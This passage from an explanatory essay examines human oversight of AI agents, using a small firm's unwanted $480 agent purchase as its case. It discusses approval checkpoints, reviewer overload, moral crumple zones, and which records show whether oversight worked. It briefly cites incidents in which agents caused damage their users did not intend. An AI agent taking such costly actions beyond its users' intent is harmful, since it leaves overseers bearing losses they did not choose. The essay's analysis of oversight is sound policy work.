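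A firm can follow this advice to the letter and still lose money, as the $480 subscription shows. A person approved the payment, but the prompt didn't follow IMDA's further recommendation to make the risk clear. IMDA also advises that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If the employee could spend only $150 without asking the owner, the agent's card should have had the same limit.

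### Laws for frontier developers

Three US state laws regulate AI developers but do not set rules for supervising agents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York will require safety frameworks from large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same date and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

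These laws deal with how a few large companies manage severe risks from their models. They don't specify who should approve the garden firm's purchases, and an agent built on a fully compliant model could still buy the subscription.

### Should the law require checkpoints?

The strictest position in this dispute is that some agents shouldn't exist. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli argue that the risk to people grows with the control they hand over. An agent that can write and run its own code without human constraints could do things that nobody thought to forbid. They cite a 1980 false alarm in which US computers indicated a Soviet missile attack and people found the error by comparing different warning systems.

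That is a good reason to keep people in control of irreversible decisions, but it doesn't settle how to supervise the partly autonomous agents already in use, which can also do serious damage, as PocketOS found. The later paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi complicates the position too, because if supervising agents wears people down, keeping a person in control protects less than it seems to. Mitchell and her co-authors could reply that this is another reason not to build agents that need so much supervision.

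A less drastic rule would allow agents but require a person to approve every action. Its main advantage is that inspectors could easily check compliance by looking for an approval beside each action. Anthropic opposes such a rule in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, arguing that it would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that what matters is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The evidence on approvals supports the first claim, since Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands.

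Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from lighter rules, and whether someone is "in a position to intervene" is much harder to inspect than an approval log. Its data on interruptions don't show whether users stepped in at the right moments. A rule could also require approval only for actions with irreversible consequences, rather than for every action or none. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports from the same study that only a tiny fraction of agents' actions had such consequences, so this rule would interrupt people far less often than approving every action would.

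If the owner must approve only irreversible actions, the workload still depends on the length of the run. The garden firm's agents make about 144,000 tool calls in five days. If one call in 10,000 were irreversible, the owner would face about 14 approvals. At one in 1,000, the owner would face 144, which would take about 80 minutes at 33 seconds each. Both are feasible, but on much longer runs even this narrow rule could cause the overload it was meant to avoid.

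Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that putting a person in the loop isn't enough. From fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they conclude that to oversee a system effectively, a person must know its abilities and limits, see enough of what it does, have meaningful control over it, and intervene in time. The employee had control, through a button that would have stopped the purchase, but couldn't see the price. Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to share the responsibility instead of leaving it to individual users.

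IMDA warns that involving several parties can diffuse accountability, and each party can then blame another. The remedy is to give each party a separate task that someone can check. The developer shows the price in the prompt, the firm sets a spending limit on the card and gives the employee time to read the prompt, and the employee reads it. Fieldwork in one laboratory can show why a lone user struggles, but not how many errors dividing the tasks this way would prevent.

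Requiring approval only for a short list of irreversible actions looks better supported than requiring it for everything. But it would do little good without some evidence that the approvers can tell a good request from a bad one.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

Critics of nominal oversight say that a company can use a reviewer who has little real control to avoid blame. When something goes wrong, the log shows that a person approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). The nearest human takes the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

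In the best-known case, an Uber test vehicle driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The safety driver could have braked but was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

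This case partly supports the criticism. The driver, who had the dullest job, took the criminal blame, although investigators had found faults in how Uber designed that job. But the driver did have a working brake, and didn't bear all of the consequences, because Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family.

There is less evidence about AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues find that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, who are told to "review" and "double-check" but given few means of doing so. That finding doesn't show who takes the blame afterwards. In the PocketOS, SaaStr and DN42 incidents, the people who suffered the loss had themselves chosen to use the agents, so these cases can't show what happens to an employee whose job is to approve requests.

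The legal texts may still let a company blame its reviewer. AB 316 stops a defendant from blaming the AI but allows evidence about the fault of "any other person", which could include the reviewer. Article 26 gives reviewers some protection by requiring the deployer to provide them with competence, authority and support. A company that failed to do so would find it harder to blame the outcome entirely on the reviewer's approval.

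To help determine whether an employee who approved a bad purchase was careless, the firm can show the same prompt, under similar conditions, to several other people who know the work. If most of them refuse the purchase, the employee probably made an avoidable mistake. If most approve it, the fault is mainly in the prompt or the workload. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved 55% of violations with a conventional prompt, so replacing one reviewer with another would often not have changed the result.

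### Records that show whether oversight worked

An approval log records only that somebody clicked. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and found that calls for human oversight often don't specify who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule the system. Companies can be just as vague, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart isn't an oversight control. It asks companies to name a reviewer, define what that person has the authority to decide and what triggers an intervention, specify whom the reviewer can turn to, and record what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

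For the garden firm, four records would cover most of this:

| Record | What the firm keeps | What would count against the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop | A written rule that the employee may refuse any purchase and pause the run, and the time a practice shutdown took | The employee needs the owner's permission, or nobody has tried the procedure |
| Time per decision | When each prompt appeared and when the employee answered, along with their other duties that day | 200 decisions in an hour while serving customers |
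| Evidence shown | A copy of the exact screen, including the price and the limit | A log that contains only the word "approved" |
| Detection rate | How many planted errors the employee caught, by type | No tests, or tests with only obvious errors |

The first three records show whether the employee had a fair chance to catch bad purchases, but only the detection rate shows how often they do. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, since few rejections or very short response times may indicate rubber-stamping. These figures are easy to collect and can show where to look, but a careful reviewer will also reject few actions if the agent is good. If the firm rewards slow responses, reviewers may leave the prompt open for longer without checking more carefully.

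A firm needs many tests to show that its reviewer catches more than 90% of a certain kind of planted error. A reviewer whose true rate was exactly 90% would catch 29 in a row only about 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), so 29 catches without a miss would support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level. With one miss, the firm would need 46 tests. At six planted errors per run, that is five runs without a miss or eight runs with one. A small firm may never collect that many, in which case it should report its result and how uncertain it is.

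Good records also create a legal risk. If a firm has measured that its reviewer catches 70% of errors, an opponent in court could use that number to show that the harm was foreseeable. A firm that never tested its reviewers has no such number to disclose, so companies have a reason not to test. This is a good argument for requiring the tests by law, at least for reviewers who approve irreversible actions. Until then, a firm can reduce the risk by acting on a poor result and recording what it changed.

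The records should be stored where neither the agent nor the people they describe can alter them, and the reviewer should be able to see the records that describe them. Article 26 sets a minimum retention period of six months for high-risk systems, but other disputes can arise later. European payment law, for example, generally gives customers up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, so the garden firm would be wise to keep purchase records for at least that long.

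For the $480 subscription, the four records might show that the employee was free to refuse, answered in three seconds, saw no price, and had never been tested on a purchase. The quick answer alone doesn't show carelessness, because the screen contained only three words and taking longer to read them wouldn't have revealed the price. The owner should therefore correct the prompt and the card limit before deciding whether the employee did anything wrong.
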